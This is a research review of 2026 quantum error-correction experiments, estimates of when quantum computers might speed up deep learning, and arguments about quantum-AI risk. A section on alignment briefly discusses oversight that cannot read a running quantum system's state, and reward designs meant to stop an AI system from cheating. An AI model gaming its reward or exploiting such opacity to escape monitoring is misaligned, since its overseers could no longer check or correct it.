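A code of distance d can repair (d − 1)/2 errors at once. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the logical error rate, which is proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold below which error correction helps. If p is a tenth of the threshold, increasing the distance by two makes logical errors ten times rarer.

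Error correction also takes time, because the computer has to repeat the checks throughout the calculation. Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate, are relatively easy to apply to logical qubits, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit built only from them. A quantum speedup therefore needs another kind of gate, usually the T gate, which rotates the amplitude of 1 by 45° in the complex plane. T gates are especially slow because applying one to a logical qubit typically requires a specially prepared "magic state".

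Trainable quantum circuits rotate qubits by arbitrary angles, which is easy on physical qubits. On logical qubits, each rotation will probably take dozens of T or similar gates, and each of those gates will take tens or hundreds of basic operations, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026).

### The error-correction record on Helios

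Quantinuum's Helios machine uses 98 electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. In October 2026, Lavasani and colleagues reported how well Helios preserved a logical qubit with codes of three sizes.

| Code distance | Physical qubits, including checks | Logical error per round of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0.055% |
| 5 | 37 | 0.0038% |
| 7 | 73 | 0.0005% |

Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported the last figure as a record low. That figure is based on three failures in 580,000 rounds, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.0003% to 0.0009%. On average, each step up in code distance made errors about 12 times rarer. If that continued, a distance-11 code would have an error rate of about 3.5 × 10^−8 and need 181 physical qubits per logical qubit.

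These runs stored a logical qubit but did not compute with it. In a second test, Lavasani and colleagues applied random Clifford operations to two logical qubits at distance 5. The error per operation was 0.007%, compared with 0.095% for unprotected qubits. Helios does not have enough qubits to repeat this test at distance 7. Neither test included T gates, and in both the decoder processed the results afterwards.

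Other error-correcting codes fit more logical qubits into the same machine. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) used one that holds two logical qubits per block. Its error rate was 0.0046% per logical qubit per round, and 0.028% per two-qubit Clifford operation.

### Decoding while the computer runs

A general quantum program requires decoding errors while it runs. In the usual method for T gates, the next operation depends on a measurement result, which the decoder must correct before the computer can continue.

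In December 2026, Quantinuum demonstrated real-time decoding on Helios with an Nvidia GPU as the decoder. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes a code that holds eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones, not counting those used for checks. Such compact codes need fewer qubits but are harder to decode. The calculation included seven decisions that depended on measurements, so it could take 128 paths.

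EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) reports that the GPU decoder took a median of 1.17 milliseconds and a maximum of 34, less than the 40 milliseconds Helios needed to run the shortest circuit. In a separate benchmark, decoding reduced the error rate of the whole eight-qubit block from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. At that rate, a 100-layer program would finish without a logical error about half the time.

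The hardest test was a Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Of 1,600 runs, 1,205 passed the built-in checks, and the outputs of those runs were correct about 65% of the time. The final decoding took place afterwards. Quantinuum warned that the results might not carry over to larger machines. The experiment shows that the parts of a fault-tolerant computer can work together, but not yet accurately enough for long programs.

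### IBM's 70 logical qubits

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates (IBM, 2026). It took about 15 minutes, and IBM described it as beyond the practical reach of classical computers. The task was to produce random bit strings with probabilities set by a particular circuit. The strings have no practical use, but the task is a standard way to compare quantum and classical computers.

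The computer only detected errors, although IBM called the experiment an error-correction demonstration. If a check failed, the researchers discarded the whole run. Detecting errors takes far fewer qubits than correcting them, so the 70 logical qubits needed only 97 physical ones. But the share of usable runs shrinks as the circuit grows. For this reason, error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely, as Martiel, Chung and colleagues acknowledge in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026).

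Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan simulated the circuit (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). IBM had arranged the qubits in a line, with gates only between neighbours. The simulation moved along the line from qubit to qubit instead of following all 2^70 amplitudes from gate to gate, and its largest table had only 2^35 entries. With 256 GPUs, it calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 of IBM's published outputs in 37 minutes. Manabe and colleagues estimate that the same GPUs could produce samples of similar quality in about 11 minutes, less time than the quantum computer took.

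The IBM team then closed the line into a ring, which removes this shortcut. The revised experiment encodes 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones and uses 314 T gates. It produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes, keeping about one run in 2,600. Manabe and colleagues consider this version out of reach for their exact method, though a better method may still appear. The claim of a quantum advantage now rests on the revised circuit, not the one IBM announced.

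IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents two other claims from the same day, by teams at the companies Qedma and Algorithmiq. Qedma's team simulated the physics of materials on up to 74 qubits, and IBM (2026) reports that several leading classical methods gave inconsistent answers. The team used error mitigation, which estimates the noise-free results but does not correct errors in the qubits.

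### Google, neutral atoms and a common benchmark

Google's Willow processor, like IBM's, uses superconducting circuits. In 2024, Google reported a distance-7 logical qubit that used 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of about 0.14% per round. This was among the first clear demonstrations that a larger code could reduce errors, but the error rate is almost 300 times that of Helios.

Neutral-atom computers hold uncharged atoms in place with laser light and can move them during a calculation. The best results include an error-correction experiment with up to 448 atoms, which *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026) describes as 2.14 times below threshold. An earlier machine ran circuits on 48 logical qubits, but according to *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026), it used a distance-2 code, which can detect a single error but not correct it. *Neutral Atom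 Quantum Computing* (2026) reports a demonstration of Shor's factoring algorithm on logical qubits.

Proctor and colleagues ran the same benchmark on the Google, IBM and Quantinuum machines, looking for the largest random circuit that each could run with a quality score of at least 61%. Circuit size is the number of operations, with each two-qubit gate counted twice. The speeds are adjusted for errors.

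| Technology | Machine | Physical qubits | Largest successful circuit | Operations per second | Error-correction result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 20 million | 0.14% error per round |
| Superconducting | IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 310,000 | Errors detected, not corrected |
| Trapped ions | Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 303 | 0.0005% error per round |
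| Neutral atoms | Research machine | Up to 448 | Not tested | Not tested | 2.14 times below threshold |

Without error correction, Helios ran circuits about seven times as large as Willow's, but Willow was about 66,000 times as fast. When Proctor and colleagues used the Steane code on Helios, the largest successful circuit shrank from 1,504 operations to 40, and the speed fell from 303 operations per second to 4.9. This test included T gates, which general programs need, while the tests behind the Helios record did not. So for general programs, this simple form of error correction still does more harm than good, although better codes should do better.

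Solving useful problems requires far larger circuits. Proctor and colleagues estimate that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take 250 million operations, and that calculating an energy level of FeMoco, a molecule that bacteria use to make fertilizer from air, would take 340 million. Current machines fall short by a factor of about 100,000.

None of these experiments measured how fast a machine can load classical data. If loading a number takes one gate, then at the speeds in the table Helios could load a few hundred numbers a second and Willow tens of millions. A modern GPU reads trillions of bytes a second from its own memory.

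None of these demonstrations trained or ran a useful machine learning model faster than a classical computer. Their tasks were to preserve a qubit, apply test operations, produce random bits or simulate physics. The newest of them, the GPU-decoding experiment, was announced on December 2, 2026.

### How AI and GPUs help quantum computers

AI already helps run quantum computers, mainly as a decoder. The most accurate decoders search through possible combinations of errors, which is often too slow during a calculation. A neural network can instead learn to recognize patterns of errors.

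Lavasani and colleagues trained a small transformer on simulated errors and tested it on data from Helios. The transformer treats each round of checks as a token and caches the keys and values of earlier rounds, as a language model does. For the largest code, it took 0.35 milliseconds per round on one GPU, roughly ten times faster than Helios produces the data. At distance 5, it made 29 mistakes in 21,600 runs, compared with 17 for the slower search program. At distance 7, it made five mistakes and the search program made three, too few to show which is more accurate.

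Superconducting machines leave much less time for decoding. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (2026) notes that estimates for future machines usually assume a response within 10 microseconds, while the real-time version of AlphaQubit 2, a neural decoder, can take up to a millisecond. The paper's own real-time decoder makes 240 times fewer logical errors than existing hardware decoders. A more accurate decoder also saves qubits, because the machine can reach the same error rate with a smaller code.

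The amount of data is another reason to use powerful classical chips. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) explains that a logical qubit in the surface code, a widely used design, produces d² − 1 bits per round, where d is the code distance. At distance 15 and a million rounds a second, each logical qubit produces 224 million bits a second. The paper favours GPUs because engineers can replace the decoder by changing the software.

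Not every quantum computer will need GPUs for decoding, however. *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (2026) describes a decoder that runs on a single ordinary CPU and keeps up with simulated programs for a planned trapped-ion computer. The planned computer has 408 logical qubits and 11,680 physical ones.

AI can also help build and calibrate the hardware. *Sustaining high-fidelity quantum logic in neutral-atom circuits via mid-circuit operations* (2026) cites work that used AI to arrange thousands of atoms into arrays without gaps. Calibration means adjusting the qubits' control signals, which drift over time. In 2025, Google researchers used the results of error checks to train a program that makes these adjustments while the processor runs. The results of error checks can also help human engineers. On Helios, unusual patterns in the results revealed a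 fault in how the machine tracked its qubits' phases, and Quantinuum fixed it in software.

### Company targets

IBM plans to deliver a fault-tolerant computer called Starling by 2029. It is designed to run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits. A program with that many gates needs an error rate of about 10^−8 per gate. The two-qubit logical operations in the Helios record experiment failed about 7,000 times as often, and they did not include T gates.

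Quantinuum is targeting the second half of 2027 for a machine called Sol and 2029 for a fully fault-tolerant one called Apollo. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* that Amazon Web Services and QuEra, which builds neutral-atom machines, promise fault-tolerant computers in the cloud by 2028. Pasqal, another neutral-atom company, aims for 20 logical qubits in 2027 and 200 in 2030.

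Quantum companies have a mixed record on earlier targets. IBM aimed to demonstrate a quantum advantage by the end of 2026, and Vellante (2026) writes in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* that this goal is generally accepted as met. IBM next aims to show an impact on industry by 2028. In its 2024 roadmap, QuEra promised 30 logical qubits in 2025 and 100 in 2026. Since the company now expects its first fault-tolerant machines in the cloud by 2028, it will probably miss the 2026 target, at least for logical qubits that can run long programs.

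Proctor and colleagues compared such plans with past progress. The largest circuit a machine could run has doubled about every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At those rates, the machines could not solve the encryption and chemistry problems until 2050 to 2070. Some companies' plans for the early 2030s would require progress about four times as fast. Fault tolerance could speed up progress that much. Errors limit unprotected qubits to roughly 10,000 operations, however many qubits a machine has, but with fault tolerance, adding qubits would allow longer calculations.

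## Estimates of when quantum computers could speed up deep learning

Even if companies build fault-tolerant quantum computers on schedule, they may not speed up AI. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a US government workshop, quantum hardware is unlikely ever to perform single operations faster than classical chips, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations. Forecasts for deep learning therefore depend on how many steps a quantum algorithm saves and how much longer each step takes.

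### The crossover method

*The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) gives a simple way to estimate how large a problem must be before a quantum computer solves it faster than a classical one. Suppose a classical algorithm takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n, a quantum one takes g(n), and one quantum step takes as long as C classical steps. The crossover size is the n at which f(n) = C × g(n), and the quantum computer is faster only on larger problems. It must also have enough qubits to hold the problem. The method compares it with a classical computer of similar cost, not with the world's best supercomputer.

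Choi and colleagues set C, the slowdown per step on a quantum computer, at one million. They multiplied a factor of about 10,000 for the faster speed of classical processors by 100 for error correction. Grover's search takes about √N steps where a classical search takes N, so the two take equally long when N = 10^6 √N, or N = 10^12, and Grover's is faster for larger N. One of their examples is a search for a DNA sequence in a library of 10^12 letters, the length of a few hundred human genomes. It would need about 40 logical qubits, which they expected IBM to reach in 2026 or 2027 with 40,000 physical qubits. The IBM machine in Proctor and colleagues' 2026 benchmark has 156 physical qubits. Loading the library would also cancel the gain unless many searches used the same loaded copy.

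*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) describes a tool that lets anyone repeat such estimates with other inputs.

### Where the slowdown of 10^13 comes from

Deep learning runs on GPUs, which do far more arithmetic per dollar than the processors in that comparison. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied three factors:

- 10^3, because a quantum gate takes longer than one classical arithmetic operation
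- 10^2 for error correction
- 10^8, because a GPU does so many more operations in parallel for the same money.

The product is a slowdown of 10^13, or ten trillion. Cloud prices from around April 2025 give the same result. An Nvidia H100 GPU did about 2 × 10^15 operations a second and cost two to four dollars an hour, so a dollar bought roughly 10^18 operations. IBM charged $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit processor. Assuming two million gates a second on each qubit, and a hundredfold reduction for error correction, a dollar bought somewhat more than 10^5 quantum operations.

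With a quadratic speedup, the crossover is where 10^13 √N = N, so N = 10^26. With a quartic speedup, the quantum computer needs only N^(1/4) steps, so the crossover is where 10^13 N^(1/4) = N, and N is about 2 × 10^17. At the prices above, 10^26 GPU operations cost about $100 million, and so do the 10^13 quantum operations that would replace them.

The estimate favours quantum computers in two ways. It counts all 27 physical qubits as if each could do error-corrected work, although a single distance-5 logical qubit on Helios took 37 physical qubits. It also counts one gate as one multiplication, although a multiplication takes hundreds of gates. But cloud prices for experimental machines may fall a long way.

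The hardware of 2026 does not clearly improve the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed about 20,000 operations a second. In Proctor and colleagues' benchmark, Google's Willow ran 20 million operations a second, but without error correction. The only error-corrected speed was 4.9 operations a second, on Helios, whose gates are much slower than those of superconducting machines.

GPUs are also improving. For a quadratic speedup, the crossover grows as the square of the slowdown, so it quadruples each time GPUs double the work they do per dollar, if quantum computers don't improve. Gundlach and colleagues note that GPU progress may stall in the 2030s, which would help quantum computers, but other classical chips might then replace GPUs.

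### What the forecast says about each part of deep learning

The table applies a fixed slowdown of 10^13 to the algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues examined. It leaves out constant factors and the extra computation needed for higher accuracy.

| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Crossover size | Needs QRAM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through N settings | N | √N | 10^26 settings | Not always |
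| Multiply two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10^13 rows | Yes |
| Attention over N tokens, k important ones each | N² | √k × N^1.5 | k × 10^26 tokens | Yes |
| Cluster n data points | n | log n | 5 × 10^14 points | Yes |
| Train a network with HHL | n | log n | 5 × 10^14 parameters or examples | In most proposals |

Matrix multiplication matters most because it makes up most of the computation in a language model. Large models use matrices with around 10,000 rows, so the quantum algorithm would save a factor of 10,000 at most. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their model's assumptions one at a time, the quantum advantage in this task almost always came after 2050. They reject quantum attention for the same reason.

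Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training. Gundlach and colleagues know of no hyperparameter search that tried more than several hundred combinations, while their forecast requires about 10^24. Grover's search fails if the result of each trial is partly random, as it usually is in training. It also has to beat classical methods that use the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones.

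Quantum computers look more promising for clustering, which AI companies use to group similar documents so they can remove duplicates and select training data. A quantum algorithm called q-means could do this in a time that hardly depends on the number of documents, provided the data fall into well-separated groups and are already in QRAM. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that errors may limit QRAM to about 2^40 (roughly 10^12) entries. Because quantum computers are currently so much slower than classical ones, q-means would need a dataset about 500 times larger than that to be faster. Hardware would have to improve a great deal before any useful problem was both large enough to benefit and small enough to fit in QRAM.

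For training, Gundlach and colleagues are "highly skeptical" of exponential speedups because HHL works only under many conditions. They think these methods could replace some classical training if those conditions were met and QRAM existed. A 2019 algorithm offers a smaller speedup, proportional to the number of connections per neuron. That number is about 16,000 in the largest Llama 3 model, far too small to offset the factor of 10^13.

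They acknowledge that their forecast extrapolates trends in superconducting qubits, sets all constant factors in the algorithms to one, and assumes that nobody finds better algorithms. It also leaves out trainable quantum circuits, because there is no formula for how long they take to learn a task. When they varied the constants by factors from a thousandth to ten thousand, most of the conclusions held. They also looked briefly at other hardware and found trapped-ion machines about a thousand times slower and a thousand times more expensive per gate than superconducting ones. They lacked the data to judge photonic computers, which might be faster.

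### Why a quadratic speedup is too small

Two other groups reached a similar conclusion from the details of error correction. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, considered an algorithm that repeats a short routine of 100 Toffoli gates. An error-corrected superconducting quantum computer would need about 170 microseconds per gate, or 17 milliseconds for the routine, while one classical processor core needs 33 nanoseconds for the same routine.

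With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer runs the routine M times and the classical one M² times. At 17 milliseconds per quantum run and 33 nanoseconds per classical run, the quantum computer is faster once M exceeds about 520,000, which takes it 2.4 hours. But most problems with quadratic speedups are easy to split among many processors. Against a million cores, M has to be a million times larger, and the quantum computer needs 280 years to break even.

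For a more realistic optimization problem, the same comparison gives a break-even time of 880,000 years. If that problem had a quartic speedup, it would be 4.9 hours.

Faster gates help a lot because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls with the square of the gate time. Since 2020, researchers have found more efficient ways to make the magic states that slow these gates down. If such methods made the gates 100 times faster, the optimization problem would break even after 32 days against a thousand cores. It would still take about 88 years against a million cores, and AI training uses even more parallel hardware than that.

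*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a single classical chip with a hypothetical future quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and a gate time of 10 microseconds. The quantum computer could do about 10,500 low-precision multiplications a second, while the chip, an Nvidia A100 GPU from 2020, does 195 trillion.

Hoefler and colleagues then calculated how many multiplications the quantum computer could perform at each step and still beat a classical computer within a million seconds, or about 12 days. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is 0.2, so even a single multiplication is too many. With a quartic speedup, it is 2.8 million. They list many current approaches to machine learning training among those unlikely to give a practical quantum speedup, and recommend problems with little data and exponential speedups, such as those in chemistry.

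The near-quartic gap that Chakrabarti and colleagues proved for linear algebra would not solve this problem. At a slowdown of 10^13, their hardest matrices would need about 2 × 10^17 entries before the quantum computer became faster, roughly 200,000 times the QRAM limit of 2^40. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future machine could take in a billion bits a second, so loading a matrix of that size would take about seven years, even with only one bit per entry.

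### Training GPT-4 in an afternoon

The three-hour estimate in David Wakeham's post for PennyLane is much more optimistic. It assumes a quadratic speedup, which would reduce GPT-4's estimated 1.4 × 10^26 training operations to about 1.2 × 10^13 steps, each one layer of a quantum circuit. The training time then depends on how many layers the computer runs per second.

| Layers per second | Basis for this speed | Training time |
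|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Physical limit for superconducting qubits at their operating temperature | 3 hours |
| 1 million | One layer per round of error correction | 135 days |
| 100,000 | Future machine of Hoefler and colleagues | 3.7 years |
| 10,000 | Roughly the speed assumed by Gundlach and colleagues | 37 years |
| 1,500 | IBM's speed in 2024, without error correction | 250 years |

Wakeham uses the speed in the first row and acknowledges that real devices do not reach it. GPT-4's training took about three months, so a quantum computer would need to run about 1.5 million error-corrected layers a second to match that time.

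Each layer would also have to be extremely reliable. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) puts recent random-circuit experiments at a few thousand operations and the hoped-for range for broad practical uses at 10^9 to 10^12. Wakeham's run would need twelve times the top of that range even if each layer contained only one operation.

The post also estimates that, at IBM's speed and $1.60 a second, a layer would cost about a tenth of a cent, so the whole run would cost about $12 billion, compared with just over $100 million for GPT-4. PennyLane's estimate that quantum training would become cheaper above 100 trillion parameters seems too low. The quantum run costs about 120 times as much as the classical one, and with a quadratic speedup that ratio falls only with the square root of the model's size. At the post's prices, the two would therefore break even at about 25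 quadrillion parameters, if the amount of training text stays the same.

This calculation and the one by Gundlach and colleagues are more consistent than they appear. GPT-4's training is just above the crossover of 10^26 that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, so a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would roughly match GPUs on cost. But no known algorithm gives a quadratic speedup for training as a whole.

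### A complete estimate for one training algorithm

*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, November 2026) estimates the runtime crossover for a specific proposal, the HHL-based gradient descent of Liu and colleagues. It calculates the crossover three times, including more of the work each time.

The first comparison covers only the quantum and classical methods for solving the linear system. With 100 nonzero weights, the quantum method is faster above about 1,000 parameters, but at that size the calculation takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, on either machine.

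Recovering 100 weights to within 1% takes about ten billion runs. Including this readout step in the estimate raises the crossover to a million parameters and 10^19 seconds, which is longer than the age of the universe.

Finally, they compared the whole procedure with ordinary gradient descent, which does not need the enlarged linear system. In this comparison, the quantum method becomes faster only above about 10^21 parameters. If the trained network keeps 10% of its weights, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the quantum method is never faster.

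In this last comparison, the quantum method could be at most about 100 times faster than ordinary training, even for an infinitely large network. A classical computer has to calculate the gradient for every parameter once to set up the linear system, while ordinary training calculates it at each of the 100 steps that the system covers.

Several assumptions make these figures uncertain. Wolf and colleagues assumed that a logical gate takes 10 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the time it takes on the future machine of Hoefler and colleagues, and that a classical processor does only a billion operations a second. A GPU is about a million times faster than that, which would push the last crossover to around 10^27 parameters. They also used an older version of HHL, which favors the classical computer, because it was the only version with a published estimate of all the resources it needs. A newer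 version might reduce the quantum time by a factor of several hundred thousand, but a run of 10^20 seconds would still take millions of years.

### Energy

A quantum computer could be slower than a GPU and still use less electricity. To test this, researchers have to compare the two on the same job, with each using a good method, but most published comparisons don't do this.

In *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models*, Knitter, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the power that an IonQ trapped-ion computer drew while it classified film reviews. A classical language model turned each review into a list of numbers, and a small quantum circuit labelled the review positive or negative. They ran circuits with up to 28 qubits and extrapolated that the quantum computer would use less energy than a GPU for circuits with more than about 34 qubits.

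But the GPU was simulating the quantum circuit, which takes roughly twice as much energy with each added qubit and isn't necessary for classifying film reviews. On the same task, an ordinary support vector machine was 89.6% accurate and the best quantum run 91.2%, a difference smaller than the statistical error on 250 reviews. Knitter and colleagues did not measure the support vector machine's energy use, and they call the simulation a kind of "worst case" for classical computing. Their most accurate 18-qubit runs also repeated each circuit 20,000 times, while the energy test used 600 repetitions. *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) had earlier estimated the crossover at 46 qubits, also by comparison with a simulation.

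*Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms* (Tu, Dubynskyi and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison, between HHL and conjugate gradients on the same system of equations. The quantum computer might gain an advantage at between 2^33 and 2^48 unknowns. It would need around 100,000 physical qubits, ten days and 10^12 to 10^13 joules. For comparison, Knitter and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 × 10^12 joules for training an entire language model. Tu and colleagues say the advantage in energy may come later than the one in time, because cooling superconducting qubits takes so much power.

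They left out loading the data and reading the answer, and assumed physical error rates about 100 times lower than those of good current machines. Their classical computer was a desktop processor that uses 50 watts for a billion operations a second, or 50 billionths of a joule per operation. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) gives figures for KAIROS, the most energy-efficient supercomputer in the world ranking as of March 2026. KAIROS does 3.1 × 10^15 operations a second on 46 kilowatts, using about 3,400 times less energy per operation than the desktop processor. The conjugate gradient method would not reach that peak efficiency, because it spends much of its time fetching data from memory. If it did reach it, the energy crossover would be at a system about 3,400 times larger.

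None of these papers compares the energy needed to train or run the same language model on quantum and classical hardware. *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* (2026) finds that handling errors dominates the energy use of today's quantum computers, ahead of cooling. It leaves a full estimate for a fault-tolerant algorithm to future work, so the quantum side of the comparison is incomplete for fault-tolerant computers.

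## Whether joining quantum computers to AI would make dangerous systems

The forecasts give little reason to expect quantum computers to speed up AI training soon. But people who fear combining the two technologies also have worries that don't depend on training speed, about encryption, human control and weak regulation.

### The claim and its premises

Wadhwa and Kop warned of a "potential to wreak havoc" in *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They consider today's AI unintelligent but already harmful, because governments and companies use it for surveillance, deepfakes and autonomous weapons with almost no regulation. They expect quantum computers to do in seconds what would take conventional computers millions of years, and they want governments to act before quantum computing also causes harm with almost no regulation.

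*Quantum Event Horizon*, a later essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, goes further. It predicts that "quantum-AI agents" smarter than people and able to break classical encryption will arrive within three to five years. The title compares their arrival to the edge of a black hole, because people might no longer be able to foresee or steer what happens after it.

| Premise | Who holds it | What it concerns |
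|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows exponentially with each added qubit | Wadhwa and Kop | AI capability |
| General AI will need quantum computing | Futurium | AI capability |
| Quantum computers could crack encryption almost instantly | Wadhwa and Kop | Codebreaking |
| Quantum-AI agents will break classical encryption | Futurium | Codebreaking |
| Measurement disturbs a quantum system, which makes it harder to monitor | Futurium | Inspection |
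| Governments failed to regulate AI and may repeat the mistake | Wadhwa and Kop | Missing regulation |
| Corporate self-regulation is not enough | Futurium | Missing regulation |

The premises about AI capability are the weakest. Extra amplitudes speed up a task only if someone has an algorithm that suits it. According to Futurium, "many experts" believe general AI will need quantum computing, but the models that found major mathematical proofs in 2026 ran on classical chips. The premises about regulation may well be right, but they would apply to any powerful technology and don't establish how dangerous this one is.

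The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2022) replied that AI is the greater danger because far more people can use it. Anyone with an internet connection can learn to train and deploy a model, while building a quantum computer costs millions or even billions. The reply compares AI to a knife and quantum computing to fusion, which could do enormous harm but is out of most people's reach. It agrees that some regulation is necessary but rejects Wadhwa and Kop's call for a return to Cold War controls on technology. It also points out that the world is already preparing for quantum codebreaking.

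The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because companies such as IBM rent out quantum computers by the second. But a user would still need a machine powerful enough to do harm, and no public machine is close to that powerful. The Next Web also expresses hope that quantum computers will free AI from its dependence on huge datasets and many GPUs, but benchmarks so far give little support for that.

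### Can quantum computers compute the uncomputable?

*On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) connects some predictions of a quantum-driven superintelligence to a mistaken belief in hypercomputation. Hypercomputation is the idea that a machine could solve problems that an ordinary computer could not solve even with unlimited time and memory.

The best-known such problem is the halting problem, which is to decide for any given program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can always do this. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that gives its own code to the first and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. If the prediction was that the second program would stop, it would run forever, and vice versa, so the prediction would always be wrong.

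Grabowska and Gunia argue that quantum computers cannot escape this limit. The hope that they could comes from amplitudes, which can take infinitely many values, so a single qubit might seem to store unlimited information. Grabowska and Gunia reply that physics limits how much information a finite space can contain, and that Holevo's bound limits what anyone can read out to one bit per qubit. They also point out that a classical computer can simulate any quantum computer, though the simulation may take exponentially longer. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, a classical one could therefore solve it too.

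This settles what quantum computers can compute in principle, but not whether they could make AI dangerous. A dangerous AI system would not have to solve the halting problem, and Grabowska and Gunia acknowledge that researchers who discuss superintelligence usually don't mention hypercomputation. Speed alone could matter. A classical computer can in principle carry out a calculation of 2^100 steps, but this would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. Grabowska and Gunia blur the distinction between impossible and too slow when they write that factoring was impossible in finite time before Shor's algorithm. Trying every divisor always works eventually, but it takes far too long for large numbers.

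Grabowska and Gunia's doubts about speed are more relevant. They note that quantum computers probably can't efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. They also discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Some quantum methods speed up the program's decisions quadratically, but it still has to wait for its environment to respond, which limits how much faster it can learn. These are good reasons to doubt that quantum computers will produce a superintelligence, but they don't prove it impossible. Grabowska and Gunia go too far when they limit exponential speedups to "special quantum cases", since one such speedup is for factoring ordinary numbers.

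### Would alignment research have to change?

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) asked whether these researchers need to understand quantum computing. They concluded that understanding it was unlikely to help with the field's main difficulties, though they called their analysis exploratory.

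Sevilla and Moreno's main reason was that quantum computers help solve problems that are already precisely defined. They knew of no case in which quantum computing had supplied the insight needed to define one, and alignment researchers had not yet agreed on a precise definition of their problem.

They also argued that much alignment work doesn't depend on hardware. A system with good goals should stay safe on a faster machine, and a design that is safe only because the system lacks computing power isn't really safe. For this work, researchers can therefore treat a quantum computer as a very fast classical one.

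This reasoning does not cover active oversight, in which people monitor a running system and intervene if something looks wrong. Overseers may want to look inside the system, but nobody can efficiently read a quantum state during a calculation. However, most of the work Sevilla and Moreno reviewed was about designing goals, so they did not expect this problem to matter much at the time.

Quantum computers could also help overseers, who could use them to quickly check some results that a classical AI system would need exponentially long to check. Overseers could base the system's reward on random outputs that only a quantum computer can generate efficiently, which would make it harder for the system to work out how to cheat. Both ideas require that the system has no quantum computer, and Sevilla and Moreno were unsure whether anyone could reliably enforce that.

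Most of this analysis still holds after the 2026 results. Sevilla and Moreno considered only gains in speed, and Zhao and colleagues have since proved an exponential gain in memory. But the same argument applies to memory, because a design that is safe only while the system is short of memory isn't really safe.

Their assumption that most safety work concerns the design of goals is less accurate today. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) describes how both companies test their models' abilities before release and add safeguards against misuse. If future models did much of their reasoning on large quantum computers, the difficulty of reading quantum states would probably affect more safety work than it would have in 2019.

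### Military uses and accountability

In July 2026, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published Wenting He's *Entangled Frontiers*, a study of military uses based on expert webinars and published work rather than new experiments. The study calls the military implications "largely speculative" and expects gradual improvements, not a revolution, in the near to medium term. It also notes that no quantum machine learning model has beaten the best classical AI in a real-world demonstration.

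The most mature use combines AI with quantum sensors rather than quantum computers. The sensors measure tiny variations in the Earth's magnetic field, and AI filters out the noise and matches the readings to a map. An aircraft or ship can then find its position even if an enemy jams satellite signals. Companies already sell these navigation systems. Similar sensors could also help an enemy detect stealthy vehicles.

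Other uses are less certain. Quantum machine learning might help attackers find weaknesses in software or help defenders notice intrusions, but according to the study, it is too early to tell which side would gain more. Researchers have also tested quantum methods for planning drone flights and detecting cyberattacks on drone swarms. The detection tests showed some measurable benefits but also technical limitations.

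The study's most specific concern is accountability. After an accident involving classical AI, investigators can inspect logs, freeze the model and replay the scenario. A quantum state collapses when someone measures it, so investigators might be unable to reconstruct how a quantum system came to classify a person as a combatant. That would make it harder to decide who was responsible and whether the system's use was lawful.

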